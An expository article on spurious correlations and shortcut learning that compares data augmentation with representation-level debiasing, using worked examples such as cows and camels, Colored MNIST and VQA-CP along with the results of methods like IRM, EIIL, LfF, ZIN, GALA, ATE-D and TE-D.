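# Data augmentation and representation-level debiasing as remedies for spurious correlations

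## Spurious correlations and two ways to remove them

In machine learning, a spurious correlation is a link between a cue and the correct label that holds in the training data but breaks down in other settings where the model is used. Most photographs of cows also show grass, so a classifier (a program that assigns a label to each input) can learn to recognize cows by the grass and then fail on a cow that stands somewhere else. *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) reports that recognition systems found and named cows on alpine pastures but missed or mislabelled cows on a beach. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a classifier that detected pneumonia well in X-rays from a number of hospitals but surprisingly badly in X-rays from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital, for instance from a metal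 token visible on the scan, and could guess reasonably well from that hospital's usual pneumonia rate.

Researchers have two main remedies. One changes the training data so that the cue stops predicting the label. The other changes the model's internal representation of each input, or how the model uses that representation, so that the cue has less influence on the answer.

Researchers use different terms for this problem. The core feature is the one that determines the label, such as the shape of the animal. "Bias" means a model's reliance on a spurious correlation, or the imbalance in the data that causes it; social prejudice is only one instance. Other writers use the terms "shortcuts", "confounders", or "the Clever Hans effect", named after a horse that appeared to do arithmetic but was picking up unrelated signals. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious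 Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, complain that the research communities using these terms share a goal but mostly cite their own work.

Spurious correlations remain a problem even in large models. *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) treats them as an important reason why current vision-language models report objects that the background suggests but the picture does not contain.

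### A hundred photographs

An invented training set has 100 photographs: 45 cows on grass, 5 cows on sand, 5 camels on grass and 45 camels on sand. Each combination of label (cow or camel) and cue (grass or sand) is a group, and a photograph's group label records which of the four groups it belongs to. A rule that uses only the background, answering "cow" for grass and "camel" for sand, has an average accuracy of 90%. But it is wrong about every cow on sand and every camel on grass, so its worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the group where it does worst, is 0%.

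Ordinary training, or empirical risk minimisation, adjusts a model to minimise its average error on the training data, with no correction for bias. Using a cue that is right nine times in ten lowers that error a great deal. It is still a little puzzling that a model uses the background when shape alone would always give the right answer. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, studied such easy tasks with simple linear classifiers and found two mechanisms behind this behaviour.

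The first comes from the way training proceeds, as the hundred photographs show. Two numbers describe each photograph. Shape is +1 for a cow and −1 for a camel, and background is +2 for grass and −2 for sand, with the larger size representing a cue that is prominent in the picture. The classifier multiplies each number by a weight, adds the results, and answers "cow" if the total is positive. Both weights start at zero. The first step of gradient descent, the usual training method, moves each weight in proportion to how well its number agrees with the label on average. This average is 1 for shape and 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 2 = 1.6 for background. Taking these averages as the weights, the classifier already follows the background after one step, so it gives a cow on sand a score of 1 × 1 − 1.6 × 2 = −2.2 and answers "camel".

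Later training steps partly correct this, because the ten exceptions now cause most of the error. But the correction is slow. Nagarajan and colleagues prove that the background's influence, relative to that of shape, shrinks only in proportion to 1/ln *t*, where *t* is training time, and that it shrinks even more slowly when the correlation is stronger.

The second mechanism arises with real photographs, where shape is spread over thousands of numbers. A classifier that uses shape alone needs larger weights the more photographs it has to fit. It can manage with smaller weights if it uses the background for the 90 typical photographs and details of shape only for the ten exceptions. Gradient descent tends towards the solution with the smallest weights, and therefore towards using the background.

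Neural networks show the expected pattern. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, trained a network to tell water birds from land birds in pictures where the background usually matched the bird. The network labelled every training picture correctly, including those in the rare groups where bird and background didn't match. On new pictures, its accuracy was 97.3% on average but 60.0% on the worst group.

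### Changing the data

Data augmentation means adding edited, recombined or generated examples to the training data. For the cows and camels, we can cut out every animal and paste a copy onto the other background. Each copy is a counterfactual example because only one thing, the background, has changed. The 45 cows on grass yield 45 new cows on sand, and the 5 cows on sand yield 5 new cows on grass. Doing the same with the camels brings every group to 50 photographs. The background rule is now right for 100 of the 200 photographs, which is no better than chance. In the calculation above, the average for background falls from 1.6 to 0, so the first step of training gives it no weight.

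The edit must keep the label correct. An editing program might paste sand behind a cow and, in blending the edges, give the cow a hump, while the label still reads "cow". Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, calls such an edit a false accept if it passes the automatic check. In Alavi's simulation with noise-free data, a single false accept among 1,000 examples drove worst-group accuracy to zero after 873 training steps. This is an extreme case, since Alavi's theorem requires that another cue, which the edits leave unchanged, still predicts the label perfectly. A penalty on large weights also restored some tolerance to false accepts. Even so, someone has to check the edits.

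### Changing the representation

A representation is the vector of numbers that a model computes from an input before its final decision. In the example, it is the pair (shape, background), and a cow on sand is (1, −2). Representation-level debiasing removes, penalises or down-weights the part of this vector that carries the cue. Setting the second number to zero turns both a cow on sand and a cow on grass into (1, 0), so no later step can recover the background.

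The final classifier may need attention too. If it had put all its weight on the background, it would now output zero for every animal. The cure is last-layer retraining: keep the representation fixed and refit only the final linear classifier, usually on balanced data. This can also serve as a remedy by itself. Leave both numbers in place, take five photographs from each group, and refit on those twenty. The background no longer predicts the label, so the new classifier has no reason to use it. (Delzer and Bender count this as a change to the dataset, because it works by sub-sampling. The border between the two remedies is not sharp.)

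In a real network, a cue such as the background lies along some direction in a space of hundreds or thousands of dimensions. Projection requires an estimate of that direction, because no coordinate is labeled "background". Given a unit vector *v* in that direction, projection replaces a representation *h* with *h* − (*h*·*v*)*v*, which has no component along *v*.

If *v* is estimated carelessly, projecting it out also removes information about shape. Suppose we subtract the average of all the sand photographs from the average of all the grass photographs. Most animals on grass are cows, so the result is (1.6, 4), which points partly along shape. Projecting it out leaves a typical cow and a typical camel only about 0.37 apart, although they differ by 2 in shape alone. Comparing cows on grass with cows on sand gives (0, 4), which is only background, but this requires group labels. *Spurious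 Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) uses differences within a class to isolate the background, then penalises the classifier for aligning with the resulting direction instead of deleting that direction.

### Whether someone must name the bias first

In the examples so far, someone already knew that the background was the problem. A bias is known if someone has identified the cue before correction starts, and unknown if the method must find it. Some cues are hard to identify because people can hardly see them. In *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) recompressed a large set of photographs so that each class of object tended to have its own compression setting, a difference largely invisible to people. As they strengthened the link between class and compression setting, the network did better on test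 pictures that shared the link and worse on the original test pictures.

Whether the bias is known is a separate question from whether a method changes the data or the representation, and published methods exist for all four combinations. People often conflate the two questions. For example, Patil, Maharana and Bansal (2023) argue in *Debiasing Multimodal Models via Causal Information Minimization* that augmentation typically depends on prior knowledge of the bias and that their own changes to the representation do not.

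| | Bias named beforehand | Bias not named |
|---|---|---|
| **Change the data** | Style-transfer augmentation | BiaSwap |
| **Change the representation** | Projective Class Artifact Compensation (P-ClArC) | Neutralizing Spurious Features (NSF) |

Style-transfer augmentation repaints photographs in other styles so that texture, which its designers had identified as the bias, no longer predicts the object. P-ClArC starts from examples that someone has labeled as containing an unwanted cue, such as a watermark. It then finds the direction in the representation associated with that label and projects that direction out.

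*BiaSwap* (Kim, Lee and Choo, 2021) does not require anyone to identify the spurious cue in advance. It first trains a classifier to be as biased as possible, using a loss that favours easy examples. Photographs that the classifier labels correctly and confidently are treated as typical, and the rest as exceptions. An image generator then uses a map of the regions behind the classifier's decisions to transfer the look of those regions from an exception to a typical photograph. If this works, a cow on grass becomes a cow on sand.

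*Let Samples Speak* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents NSF, a method that works on the representation vectors. NSF computes the average representation of each class and flags the examples that lie closer to the other class's average than to their own. In the invented data, the average cow is (1, 1.6) and the average camel is (−1, −1.6). A cow on sand, at (1, −2), is nearer to the camel average, so NSF flags it. Giving the flagged and unflagged cows equal weight cancels out the background and puts the centre of the class at (1, 0). NSF then learns a transformation that moves every cow towards this centre and every camel towards the camel centre, computed the same way, and refits the classifier.

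Both methods rely on an assumption about the bias instead of its name. Kim and colleagues assume that the bias is easier to learn than the core feature. Li and colleagues assume that it is stronger, and NSF depends on this assumption. If the background numbers in the example were ±1 instead of ±2, the cows on sand would lie closer to the other cows and NSF would flag none of them. A proof discussed with the coloured digits shows that some assumption of this kind is unavoidable.

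### What to compare

The choice of method should depend on worst-group accuracy, what people need to know beforehand, how much work the method takes, and what happens when the bias changes.

How much a method depends on prior knowledge of the bias is easy to underestimate. Most methods have settings, such as how long to train or how strong a penalty to apply, and researchers choose them by testing candidates on validation data, a set of examples kept out of training. If those examples carry group labels, someone has already identified the bias. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, point out that several methods that need no group labels for training still rely on them to choose settings.

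Group labels in the validation data can change which setting is chosen. Suppose one setting produces the background rule and another produces a model that is right 88% of the time in every group. On validation data with the same imbalance as the training data, average accuracy favours the background rule, 90% to 88%. Espinosa Zarlenga, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Bias Mitigation Without Privileged Information*, call the loss from such choices the price of unawareness. They measure it by dividing the best worst-group accuracy that any candidate setting reaches on test data by the worst-group accuracy of the setting with the highest average validation accuracy. A method with no loss scores 1. The loss can cancel a method's whole benefit. On a dataset of celebrity faces, *Unsupervised Concept Discovery Mitigates Spurious Correlations* (2024) reports that many methods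 that infer the groups did worse than ordinary training when their settings were chosen without group labels. Even with labels, validation may not help much if a group has few examples. With five cows on sand in the validation set, one photograph changes that group's accuracy by 20 percentage points, and Delzer and Bender found that this kind of scarcity made the choice of settings unreliable.

Methods differ in how much annotation, expert time and computing they need, and one that needs less of one can need more of another. BiaSwap needs no bias labels but requires training an image generator. NSF adds one transformation to a frozen network, which takes minutes. Pasting animals onto new backgrounds takes little computing, but someone has to think of it and inspect the results.

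The strength of a bias may differ between environments, meaning parts of the data such as one hospital or one year, and the bias may even reverse. A model that ignores grass and sand is protected from these changes, but not from a new background such as snow, because neither the pasted copies nor the deleted direction involved snow.

Removing one cue can also expose another. Suppose fences are common in the cow photographs and rare in the camel ones, and a fence adds 1.5 to the total while its absence subtracts 1.5. A model that adds up shape, background and fence gives a fenced cow on sand 1 − 2 + 1.5 = 0.5, and answers "cow". Neutralising the fence lowers the total to −1, and the answer becomes "camel". Alavi proves, for a simplified linear model, that covering more cues never lowers worst-group accuracy but can lower accuracy for particular groups in this way. Stojnić and colleagues saw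 the opposite with their invisible cues, where training a correction against compression traces also reduced sensitivity to camera traces. The two kinds of trace are probably similar enough at the pixel level for one correction to work on both, which seems unlikely for fences and sand.

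## Coloured digits and the need for some prior knowledge

A dataset of coloured digits shows why methods such as BiaSwap and NSF need some assumption about the bias. Two tasks can produce identical training data, and the cue that a model should ignore in one task is the core feature in the other.

*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) introduced the Colored MNIST dataset, and *Invariant Risk Minimization Games* (2020) describes the procedure for building it. The task is to tell handwritten digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9. The procedure flips each label with a probability of 25%, so shape predicts the label only 75% of the time, and then colours every digit red or green. The colour matches the label in 80% of the 30,000 images in one training environment, 90% of the 30,000 in the other, and only 10% of the 10,000 test images. Across all the training data, colour matches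 the label 85% of the time, so it predicts the label better than shape does. A model that predicts from colour alone therefore scores only 10% on the test images.

### Two tasks with the same training data

*ZIN* (Lin, Tan and colleagues, 2022) introduces a counterpart to this dataset in which colour is the core feature and shape is the unstable one. Colour matches the label 85% of the time everywhere. Classifying digit images by colour is unusual, but a learning program receives only images and labels, with nothing to indicate that the task is about digits.

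| | Shape matches label | Colour matches label |
|---|---|---|
| **Shape is core:** environment 1 | 75% | 80% |
| environment 2 | 75% | 90% |
| both pooled | 75% | 85% |
| **Colour is core:** environment 1 | 80% | 85% |
| environment 2 | 70% | 85% |
| both pooled | 75% | 85% |

Now suppose someone pools the two training environments, as people usually do. When shape is core, the recipe picks the colour by looking at the label alone, so whether the colour matches has nothing to do with whether the shape does. The probabilities therefore multiply:

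- shape and colour both match the label: 0.75 × 0.85 = 0.6375
- only shape matches: 0.75 × 0.15 = 0.1125
- only colour matches: 0.25 × 0.85 = 0.2125
- neither matches: 0.25 × 0.15 = 0.0375

When colour is core, the label follows the colour with probability 0.85, and the shape then follows the label with an average probability of 0.75. These two numbers are the same as in the other version, so multiplying them gives the same four results. Both labels are equally common in each version, so the pooled data have the same distribution in both.

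A method that sees only the pooled images and labels must therefore treat the two tasks alike. If its classifier follows colour, it scores 10% on the test where shape is core and 85% on the test where colour is core and shape matches the label only 10% of the time. If it follows shape, it scores 75% and 10%. If it chooses at random whenever the two disagree, it scores 42.5% and 47.5%, both worse than guessing without the image. More data of the same kind cannot help, because the pooled images and labels have the same distribution in both tasks.

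The digits are not a special case. Lin and colleagues prove, as their Theorem 1, that whenever a process of this kind generates some distribution of inputs and labels, another process generates the same distribution from a different set of core features, and that set includes something that was spurious in the original. The proof swaps the roles. Start with the cue, draw a label for it at the frequencies found in the pooled data, then draw the old core feature to go with that cue and label, again at the frequencies found. By the chain rule of probability,

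P(cue) × P(label | cue) × P(core | label, cue) = P(core, cue, label),

so the result has the original distribution. Applied to the digits, the swap gives the version in which colour is core.

In *Nuisances via Negativa*, Puli, Joshi and colleagues (2022) prove that for any learning algorithm, there is a task whose versions differ in how the cue is linked to the label, and on which the algorithm fails. Some classifier is right 90% of the time on every version, but the algorithm, trained on one version, does no better than chance on some other version.

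### How four methods did on both versions

Lin and colleagues then trained models on both sets of digits, by ordinary training and by three methods meant to resist spurious correlations.

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM), the method of Arjovsky and colleagues, requires a label for the environment each example came from. It aims to learn a representation on which the same final classifier is optimal in every environment. When shape is core, colour fails this test because a classifier that uses colour should be 80% confident in one environment and 90% in the other, while one that uses shape should be 75% confident in both. In practice, IRM adds to the training loss a penalty that grows when scaling the classifier's outputs up or down would lower the loss in one of the environments.

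*Environment Inference for Invariant Learning* (Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel, 2020) introduces EIIL, which infers the environments itself. It first trains a reference model in the ordinary way. It then splits the training examples into two environments, chosen so that the relationship between the reference model's features and the label differs as much as possible between them, and runs IRM on these environments. If the reference model uses only colour, one environment contains the digits whose colour matches the label and the other contains the rest.

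*Learning from Failure* (LfF; Nam, Cha and colleagues, 2020) trains two networks side by side. As in BiaSwap, the first network's loss favours easy examples, which pushes the network towards whatever it learned first. The second network concentrates on the examples the first one fails on, because it weights each example by the first network's loss divided by the sum of both networks' losses. If the first network's loss is 3 and the second's is 1, the weight is 0.75; if the losses are 0.1 and 1, it is 0.09.

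| Method | Information besides images and labels | Test accuracy, shape core | Test accuracy, colour core |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | None | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| EIIL | None | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| LfF | None | 21.2% | 74.2% |
| IRM | Environments | 66.4% | 84.7% |
| Ordinary training on the core feature alone | The core feature | 72.1% | 85.0% |

Only IRM did well on both versions. EIIL did slightly better than IRM when shape was the core feature, but collapsed when colour was the core feature. Ordinary training relies on colour in both versions, so EIIL treats colour as the spurious feature in both.

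Creager and colleagues had identified this dependence, writing that the ideal split requires prior knowledge of the cue or of a reference model that extracts it. They tested it by varying the share of flipped labels. With more than 20% flipped, colour predicts the label better than shape does, and EIIL matched or beat IRM with the dataset's own environments. With fewer than 10% flipped, shape is the better predictor, and ordinary training did well while EIIL failed. But EIIL did well at every noise level when they replaced the reference model with a hand-written rule that reads only colour, which requires knowing that colour is the bias.

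Nam and colleagues based LfF on their conclusion that a cue is harmful only if it is easier to learn than the core feature, and that networks learn such a cue early in training. In one experiment, they coloured ten digits so that each had a typical colour. This bias cut accuracy on balanced test data from 96.4% to 50.3% when the task was to name the digit, but only from 100% to 99.97% when the task was to name the colour.

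That makes the 21.2% in the table surprising, because colour is the kind of easy cue that LfF should detect. On Nam and colleagues' digits, LfF raised accuracy from 35.3% to 63.4% even when 99.5% of the training images had the typical colour. Those digits had no flipped labels, which may partly explain the difference. In Lin and colleagues' data, a quarter of the exceptions to the colour rule also have the wrong label for their shape, and LfF gives weight to these along with the useful exceptions.

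Methods like EIIL assume that the spurious cue is easier to learn than the core feature. Users have to know beforehand whether this is true, because the pooled data cannot settle it. If the core feature is easier, ordinary training does little damage (80.1% accuracy against a possible 85.0%) and no remedy is needed, but using EIIL anyway cut accuracy to 17.8%. The assumption seems to hold well enough on the waterbird pictures, where EIIL raised worst-group accuracy from 60.3% to 78.7%, compared with 84.6% for a method that had the group labels. EIIL worked better there when Creager and colleagues did not fully train the reference model, probably because networks learn the background early.

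### What each remedy takes for granted

The obvious data augmentation for the digits is to add a copy of each one in the other colour, with the same label. Colour then matches the label half the time and shape still matches it 75% of the time, so the model learns shape. This is the right repair if shape is the core feature, but if colour is core, recolouring removes the core feature and the model scores about 10% on the test, which nobody could have predicted from the pooled data alone.

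Recolouring supplies the missing assumption explicitly. Whoever writes the recolouring program has to decide that the colour may change while the label stays the same, and anyone who knows the task can dispute that decision. Deleting the colour direction from a representation involves the same decision. A method for unknown biases also rests on an assumption, such as "the cue is whatever the network learns first", but someone can run the program without noticing it. Nam and colleagues openly describe their principle as a "cheaper, yet generic form of human knowledge". Lin and colleagues ask other researchers to be equally explicit about their assumptions.

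Prior knowledge can also be about the core feature rather than the spurious cue, and Puli and colleagues use augmentation to express it. Cutting a photograph of a cow into squares and shuffling them destroys the cow's shape but keeps the grass. A model that can still predict the label from shuffled photographs must be relying on something other than shape. It can then serve as the biased model in a method of the same family as LfF, whose second model learns not to rely on whatever the biased one used. This requires knowing that the arrangement of the parts matters, but not that grass is a spurious cue. The corruption has to be chosen with some care, since replacing every pixel with noise would remove the grass as well.

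Augmentation can also rely on a guess about the bias, and a wrong guess then ends up in the data. Chen, Bian and colleagues (2023), in *Does Invariant Graph Learning via Environment Augmentation Learn Invariance?*, studied this for graphs, such as molecules represented as atoms and bonds, where one piece is the core feature and another is the cue. Some methods estimate which piece is core, attach it to pieces of other graphs and keep its label. If a method mistakes the cue for the core, the new graphs preserve the cue and scramble the core. In their example, the core piece disagrees with the label 25% of the time before this augmentation and 50% after it, while the cue disagrees 15% of the time throughout. In their experiments, one such method, GREA, performed about the same as ordinary training of the same architecture. Where the core piece was clearly the better predictor, GREA scored 82.9%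 and ordinary training 83.8%; where the cue was, they scored 39.0% and 38.3%.

### Time stamps and other records

IRM could distinguish the two sets of digits because its training data were separated by environment. Arjovsky and colleagues point out that researchers routinely discard this information when they shuffle their data. If 80% of the cows photographed in one country stand on grass, and 90% of those in another, the difference is a reason not to rely on grass to identify cows, but pooling the photographs hides that difference.

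Often nobody has recorded the environments, but the data come with some other record, such as a time stamp or a location. Lin and colleagues' own method, ZIN, learns to divide the examples into environments using only that record. It searches for the division in which the classifier's features are least stable, and trains the classifier to be stable across it. They prove that, under some further assumptions, this finds the core features if two conditions hold, and that it can fail if either does not:

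1. Once the core features are known, the record gives no further information about the label.
2. For every cue, some division based on the record makes the cue's link to the label vary.

The first condition rules out using the label itself as the record, since putting all the examples with one label into one environment would make even the core feature look unstable. Lin and colleagues show that EIIL breaks this condition because it assigns each training example to an environment individually, using the example's label.

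They tested the time stamp on simulated data. A core feature predicted the label 90% of the time throughout. A cue matched the label 99.9% of the time in the first half of the period and 70% in the second. On the worst of four test sets, ordinary training scored 57.3%, EIIL 16.8%, ZIN with the time stamp 85.4%, and IRM given the true split into halves 85.5%. In another simulation, the cue's strength varied along only one of two map coordinates. ZIN scored 77.2% with that coordinate and 16.8% with the other, which violates the second condition because the cue's strength does not vary along it.

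ZIN's results were less clean with real records. Lin and colleagues trained classifiers to recognise smiles in photographs where smiling was correlated with gender, and gave ZIN other annotations such as "young" and "eyeglasses". Ordinary training scored 47.6% on the worst test set. ZIN did no better with one annotation but reached 67.3% with seven, while IRM, which had the gender labels, reached 75.0%. In a task of classifying land cover from satellite data, with Africa as the test region, ordinary training scored 58.3%, ZIN with climate records 62.5%, and ZIN with locations 66.1%. Lin and colleagues attributed the weaker result with climate to the first condition, since climate helps predict what grows in a place.

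Using a time stamp thus replaces an assumption about the cue with one about the time stamp. Chen and colleagues object that nobody can verify Lin and colleagues' conditions without further assumptions, and that suitable records for graphs are often unavailable or expensive. They are right, but someone who knows how the data were produced may find it easier to judge whether the date affects the label than to list every cue a network might use.

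IRM can fail even when the environments are given. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) reports digit experiments in which the practical version of IRM failed, most clearly when colour was the stable feature. Creager and colleagues cite a careful comparison on several image tasks in which neither IRM nor similar methods consistently beat ordinary training.

### A positive result and the condition behind it

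Chen and colleagues also try to do without environments and records. They assume that, across the environments behind the pooled data, the link between each cue and the label varies while the core feature's link stays fixed. They also assume that whichever of the two predicts the label better does so in every environment. This second assumption excludes, for example, a core feature that is right 80% of the time everywhere combined with a cue that is right 90% of the time in one environment and 70% in the other. In the pooled data, both would be right 80% of the time and nothing would distinguish them.

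The GALA method trains an assistant model in the ordinary way and separates the graphs it classifies correctly from those it gets wrong. It then looks for the piece that graphs with the same label share across the two groups. On artificial graphs where the cue was much stronger than the core piece (0.9 against 0.7), GALA scored 72.5% and ordinary training 42.7%. Where the core piece was stronger (0.8 against 0.6), GALA scored 84.3% and ordinary training 77.3%.

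Chen and colleagues state that their second assumption resolves Lin and colleagues' counterexample. The assumption excludes some ambiguous cases, but not the coloured digits. Colour predicts the label better than shape in all four training environments in the table above, so both versions satisfy both assumptions and still give the same pooled data. For graphs built with those numbers, with core and cue pieces of equal size, GALA would have to return the same answer for both versions and be wrong about one.

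The guarantee must therefore depend on a further condition in Chen and colleagues' theorem, that within each class the strongest cues among the correctly classified graphs share no information with the strongest cues among the misclassified ones. This is in effect an assumption about what the assistant model learns. The experiments leave it largely untested, because no two of the four artificial datasets differ only in having the strengths of core and cue swapped.

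### How different the environments must be

In the coloured digits, the rate at which colour matches the label differs by ten percentage points between environments. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, worked out how the size of such a difference matters for linear models with normally distributed features. Their measure of the difference, γ, is roughly how much a cue's average value changes between environments when the core feature is held fixed. If the cues depend on the label in the same way in every environment, all the environments have the same distribution, and no method can identify the core features, even with unlimited data.

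If there is some variation, the number of examples needed from each environment is proportional to

k(d − k) / (mγ²),

where d is the number of dimensions of the input, k the number that belong to the core, and m the number of environments. Halving the separation quadruples the data needed. The reason is familiar from opinion polls: sampling error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so detecting half the difference takes four times the sample. The formula also presupposes that the environments between them shift the cues in every possible direction, which takes at least d − k + 1 environments. Other structure in the data can make fewer suffice. For someone planning to collect data, one hospital unlike the others may be worth more than many further scans from similar ones.

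Even when the data are sufficient to identify the core feature, finding it may take too long. Zhou and colleagues construct datasets, with as few as two environments, in which the core feature is a combination of a few inputs hidden among many. An exhaustive search can find it from a reasonable amount of data, but the search time grows exponentially. Any fast algorithm that found it could also be used to recover a hidden sparse pattern in another problem, which Zhou and colleagues assume is intractable. Well-known conjectures about hidden patterns in random graphs motivate this assumption but do not imply it. In their simulations, which did not use the constructed datasets, the best fast method needed up to 27 times as many examples as exhaustive search to reach the same accuracy.

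This hardness result concerns the worst case, and Zhou and colleagues also list conditions under which fast methods succeed. One is that each cue's correlation with the label visibly changes between environments while the core feature's does not. They think the coloured digits roughly meet this condition, which is easy to check by comparing how well each feature predicts the label in each environment. In the original digits, colour's accuracy changes from 80% to 90% between environments, while shape's stays at 75%.

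## Visual question answering and the argument for changing representations

The coloured digits have two features, shape and colour, but in larger tasks nobody can list every cue a network might use. Patil and colleagues see this as a reason to change representations instead of data. They make the argument for visual question answering, in which a program answers a question about a picture, such as "What color is the dog?" *VQA* (Agrawal, Lu and colleagues, 2015) proposed the task and provided a dataset of about 250,000 images and 760,000 questions. Most models treat the task as classification, choosing from a fixed list of a thousand or more candidate answers.

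The best-known spurious cue is the question's first few words. Models tend to answer "2" to questions that begin "How many", "white" to "What color is" and "yes" to "Is the", whatever the picture shows. This works rather well, even on a version of the dataset that researchers had tried to balance by finding a second, similar picture with a different answer for every question. On that version, Agrawal, Batra and colleagues (2017) report in *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer* that a model given only the questions got 43% right, while models with pictures got 52% to 60%.

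Unlike the grass behind a cow, the first words of a question are partly useful, because "What color" shows that the answer is a colour. A model needs that information but shouldn't use it to guess *which* colour. In *MUTANT*, Gokhale, Banerjee and colleagues (2020) call the useful part positive bias and the harmful part negative bias. Deleting everything the first words contribute to the representation would remove both.

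### A test with different answer frequencies

To measure the habit, Agrawal and colleagues built VQA-CP, short for "visual question answering under changing priors". They pooled the existing training and validation questions and grouped them by opening words and correct answer. "What color is the dog?" and "What color is the plate?" went into the same group if the answer to both was "white", but a question with the same opening words and the answer "black" went into another. They then assigned each whole group to either the training set or the test set, and made sure that nearly all the words in the test questions also occurred in training.

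As a result, an answer that is common in training for questions with a given opening is rare in the test for questions with the same opening. In one version of VQA-CP, the most frequent answer to questions starting "What sport" is tennis in training and skiing in the test. The coloured-digits test is similar, because colour mostly points to the wrong label there. The question-only model's accuracy fell from 43% to 16%, and that of the winner of a 2016 visual question answering competition fell from 60% to 36%.

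### The case against augmentation

Patil and colleagues give three reasons for preferring their own method over data augmentation. First, designing edits requires knowing the bias beforehand, and that knowledge may be incomplete or wrong. Second, making the new examples takes time and money, and choosing suitable edits takes domain expertise. Third, a fixed set of edits stops being useful when biases keep changing, whereas a method that extracts the bias from the representation can adapt.

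Their best example of the need for prior knowledge is a bias that few people would think of. If most training questions about colour concern the object in the middle of the picture, a model may learn to name the colour of whatever is there, and then give the wrong colour for a toaster to one side. A person who checked the questions and the pictures separately would miss this cue, because it lies in the combination of the two.

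They propose two methods, ATE-D and TE-D, named after the average treatment effect and the total effect in causal inference. Both treat the bias as a confounder, a hidden variable that influences the features and the answer. Both start from a model that has already learned the bias, in this case LXMERT, a network for images and text.

### ATE-D: turning down what is common

If *m* stands for the features, *a* for the answer and *c* for the confounder, causal theory recommends averaging over the confounder:

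P(*a* | do(*m*)) = Σ P(*c*) P(*a* | *m*, *c*), summed over all values of *c*.

For the cows, this would mean judging each animal as if its background had been drawn at random. But nobody has recorded *c*, so ATE-D constructs a substitute and approximates the average by reweighting the features:

1. Run the biased model on the training examples and collect its feature vectors.
2. Train a small autoencoder on these vectors. Its encoder *E* compresses each vector into a short code, and its decoder tries to reconstruct the vector from the code.
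3. Cluster the codes and keep ten typical ones, *g*₁ to *g*₁₀.
4. Give each feature vector *r* the weight *w* = 1 − (1/10) Σ cos(*E*(*r*), *g*ⱼ), where cos measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction, and replace *r* with *wr*.
5. Fine-tune the model for five passes through the data.

A vector shrinks to 30% of its length if its code has an average similarity of 0.7 to the ten typical codes. If its code matches one of them exactly but is unrelated to the other nine, it shrinks only to 90%, so the correction is small unless the typical codes resemble each other.

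The autoencoder never receives the answers. It keeps whatever varies most, which Patil and colleagues assume is the bias. This assumption holds for the invented cow photographs, where a linear autoencoder that compresses (shape, background) to a single number keeps the direction (0.40, 0.92), which is mostly background. If the background numbers were ±0.5 instead of ±2, it would keep (0.92, 0.40), which is mostly shape, and ATE-D would turn down the core feature.

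### TE-D: subtracting what is simple

TE-D does use the answers. From the biased model's feature vector *z*, a small network computes a bias vector *c*, passing through fewer dimensions on the way. A classifier has to predict the answer from *c* alone, which keeps *c* predictive. At the same time, a penalty strips out any information that the prediction can spare. The penalty is the rate-distortion function, which estimates how many bits per vector it takes to store a set of vectors to a precision ε:

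R = ½ log₂ det(I + (*d*/ε²) Σ),

where *d* is the number of dimensions, I the identity matrix and Σ the covariance matrix of the bias vectors.

R is high when the vectors vary in many directions. For example, with two dimensions, a precision of 1 and a total variance of 3, R is ½ log₂ 7, or about 1.4 bits, if all the variance lies in one direction, and 2 bits if it is split evenly between the two. The penalty therefore favours a few simple patterns over many subtle ones.

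TE-D then subtracts the bias vector, *z*′ = *z* − *c*, and predicts the answer from *z*′. A cow on sand at (1, −2), with bias vector (0, −2), becomes (1, 0), the same result as projection. But TE-D computes a separate *c* for each example, while projection deletes one fixed direction. The full training loss is the sum of both classifiers' errors, the penalty on R, and a contrastive term meant to keep *z*′ similar to *z* and unlike *c*.

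Both methods thus treat the simplest information that predicts the answer as the bias. Patil and colleagues correctly write that they need no "predefined assumptions about specific biases", but they still assume that the simplest information is the bias. The coloured digits showed that some assumption of this kind is unavoidable, and TE-D would probably subtract colour from the digits even where colour is the core feature.

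For VQA-CP the assumption looks reasonable. The classifier attached to TE-D's bias vectors concentrated on 0.34% of the possible answers, which account for about 67% of the training questions, and its predictions on the test questions followed the training frequencies. But it also got 28% of the test questions right, on a test designed to penalize this bias, whereas Agrawal and colleagues' question-only model got 16%. The comparison is rough because the models differ, but the bias vectors probably contain some real information about the pictures, which TE-D also subtracts.

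### Results on VQA-CP

Patil and colleagues compared their methods with D-VQA, which Wen, Xu and colleagues (2021) present in *Debiased Visual Question Answering from Feature and Sample Perspectives*. D-VQA combines both remedies. To debias the features, it trains one branch to answer from the question alone and another from the picture alone, estimates how much of what they learn is harmful, and subtracts it. To augment the data, it pairs questions with random pictures from the same batch, and pictures with random questions, and trains the model not to give the original answer to these pairs. This training penalizes a model that answers "tennis" to "What sport is this?" when the picture shows a kitchen.

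GenB, another method in the comparison, trains a second model to reproduce the bias instead of adding examples. It then weakens the main model's training signal for answers that the second model already predicts.

| Method, all on LXMERT | Accuracy on VQA-CP | Added computing (million operations) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 41.2% | – |
| ATE-D | 42.2% | 0.7 |
| TE-D | 43.4% | 8.8 |
| D-VQA, features only | 43.9% | 18.9 |
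| D-VQA, features only, plus TE-D | 44.6% | 27.7 |
| D-VQA, complete | 52.4% | 25.0 |
| GenB | 52.8% | 50.2 |

The mismatched pairs raised D-VQA's accuracy by 8.5 percentage points and added about 6 million operations. Adding TE-D to the same starting point raised accuracy by 0.7 points and added 8.8 million operations. Patil and colleagues acknowledge the gap in their limitations section, writing that augmentation and sample balancing, "although cumbersome, are more effective than feature-based debiasing approaches", including their own. But CD-VQA, which they class with augmentation, reached only 42.1%.

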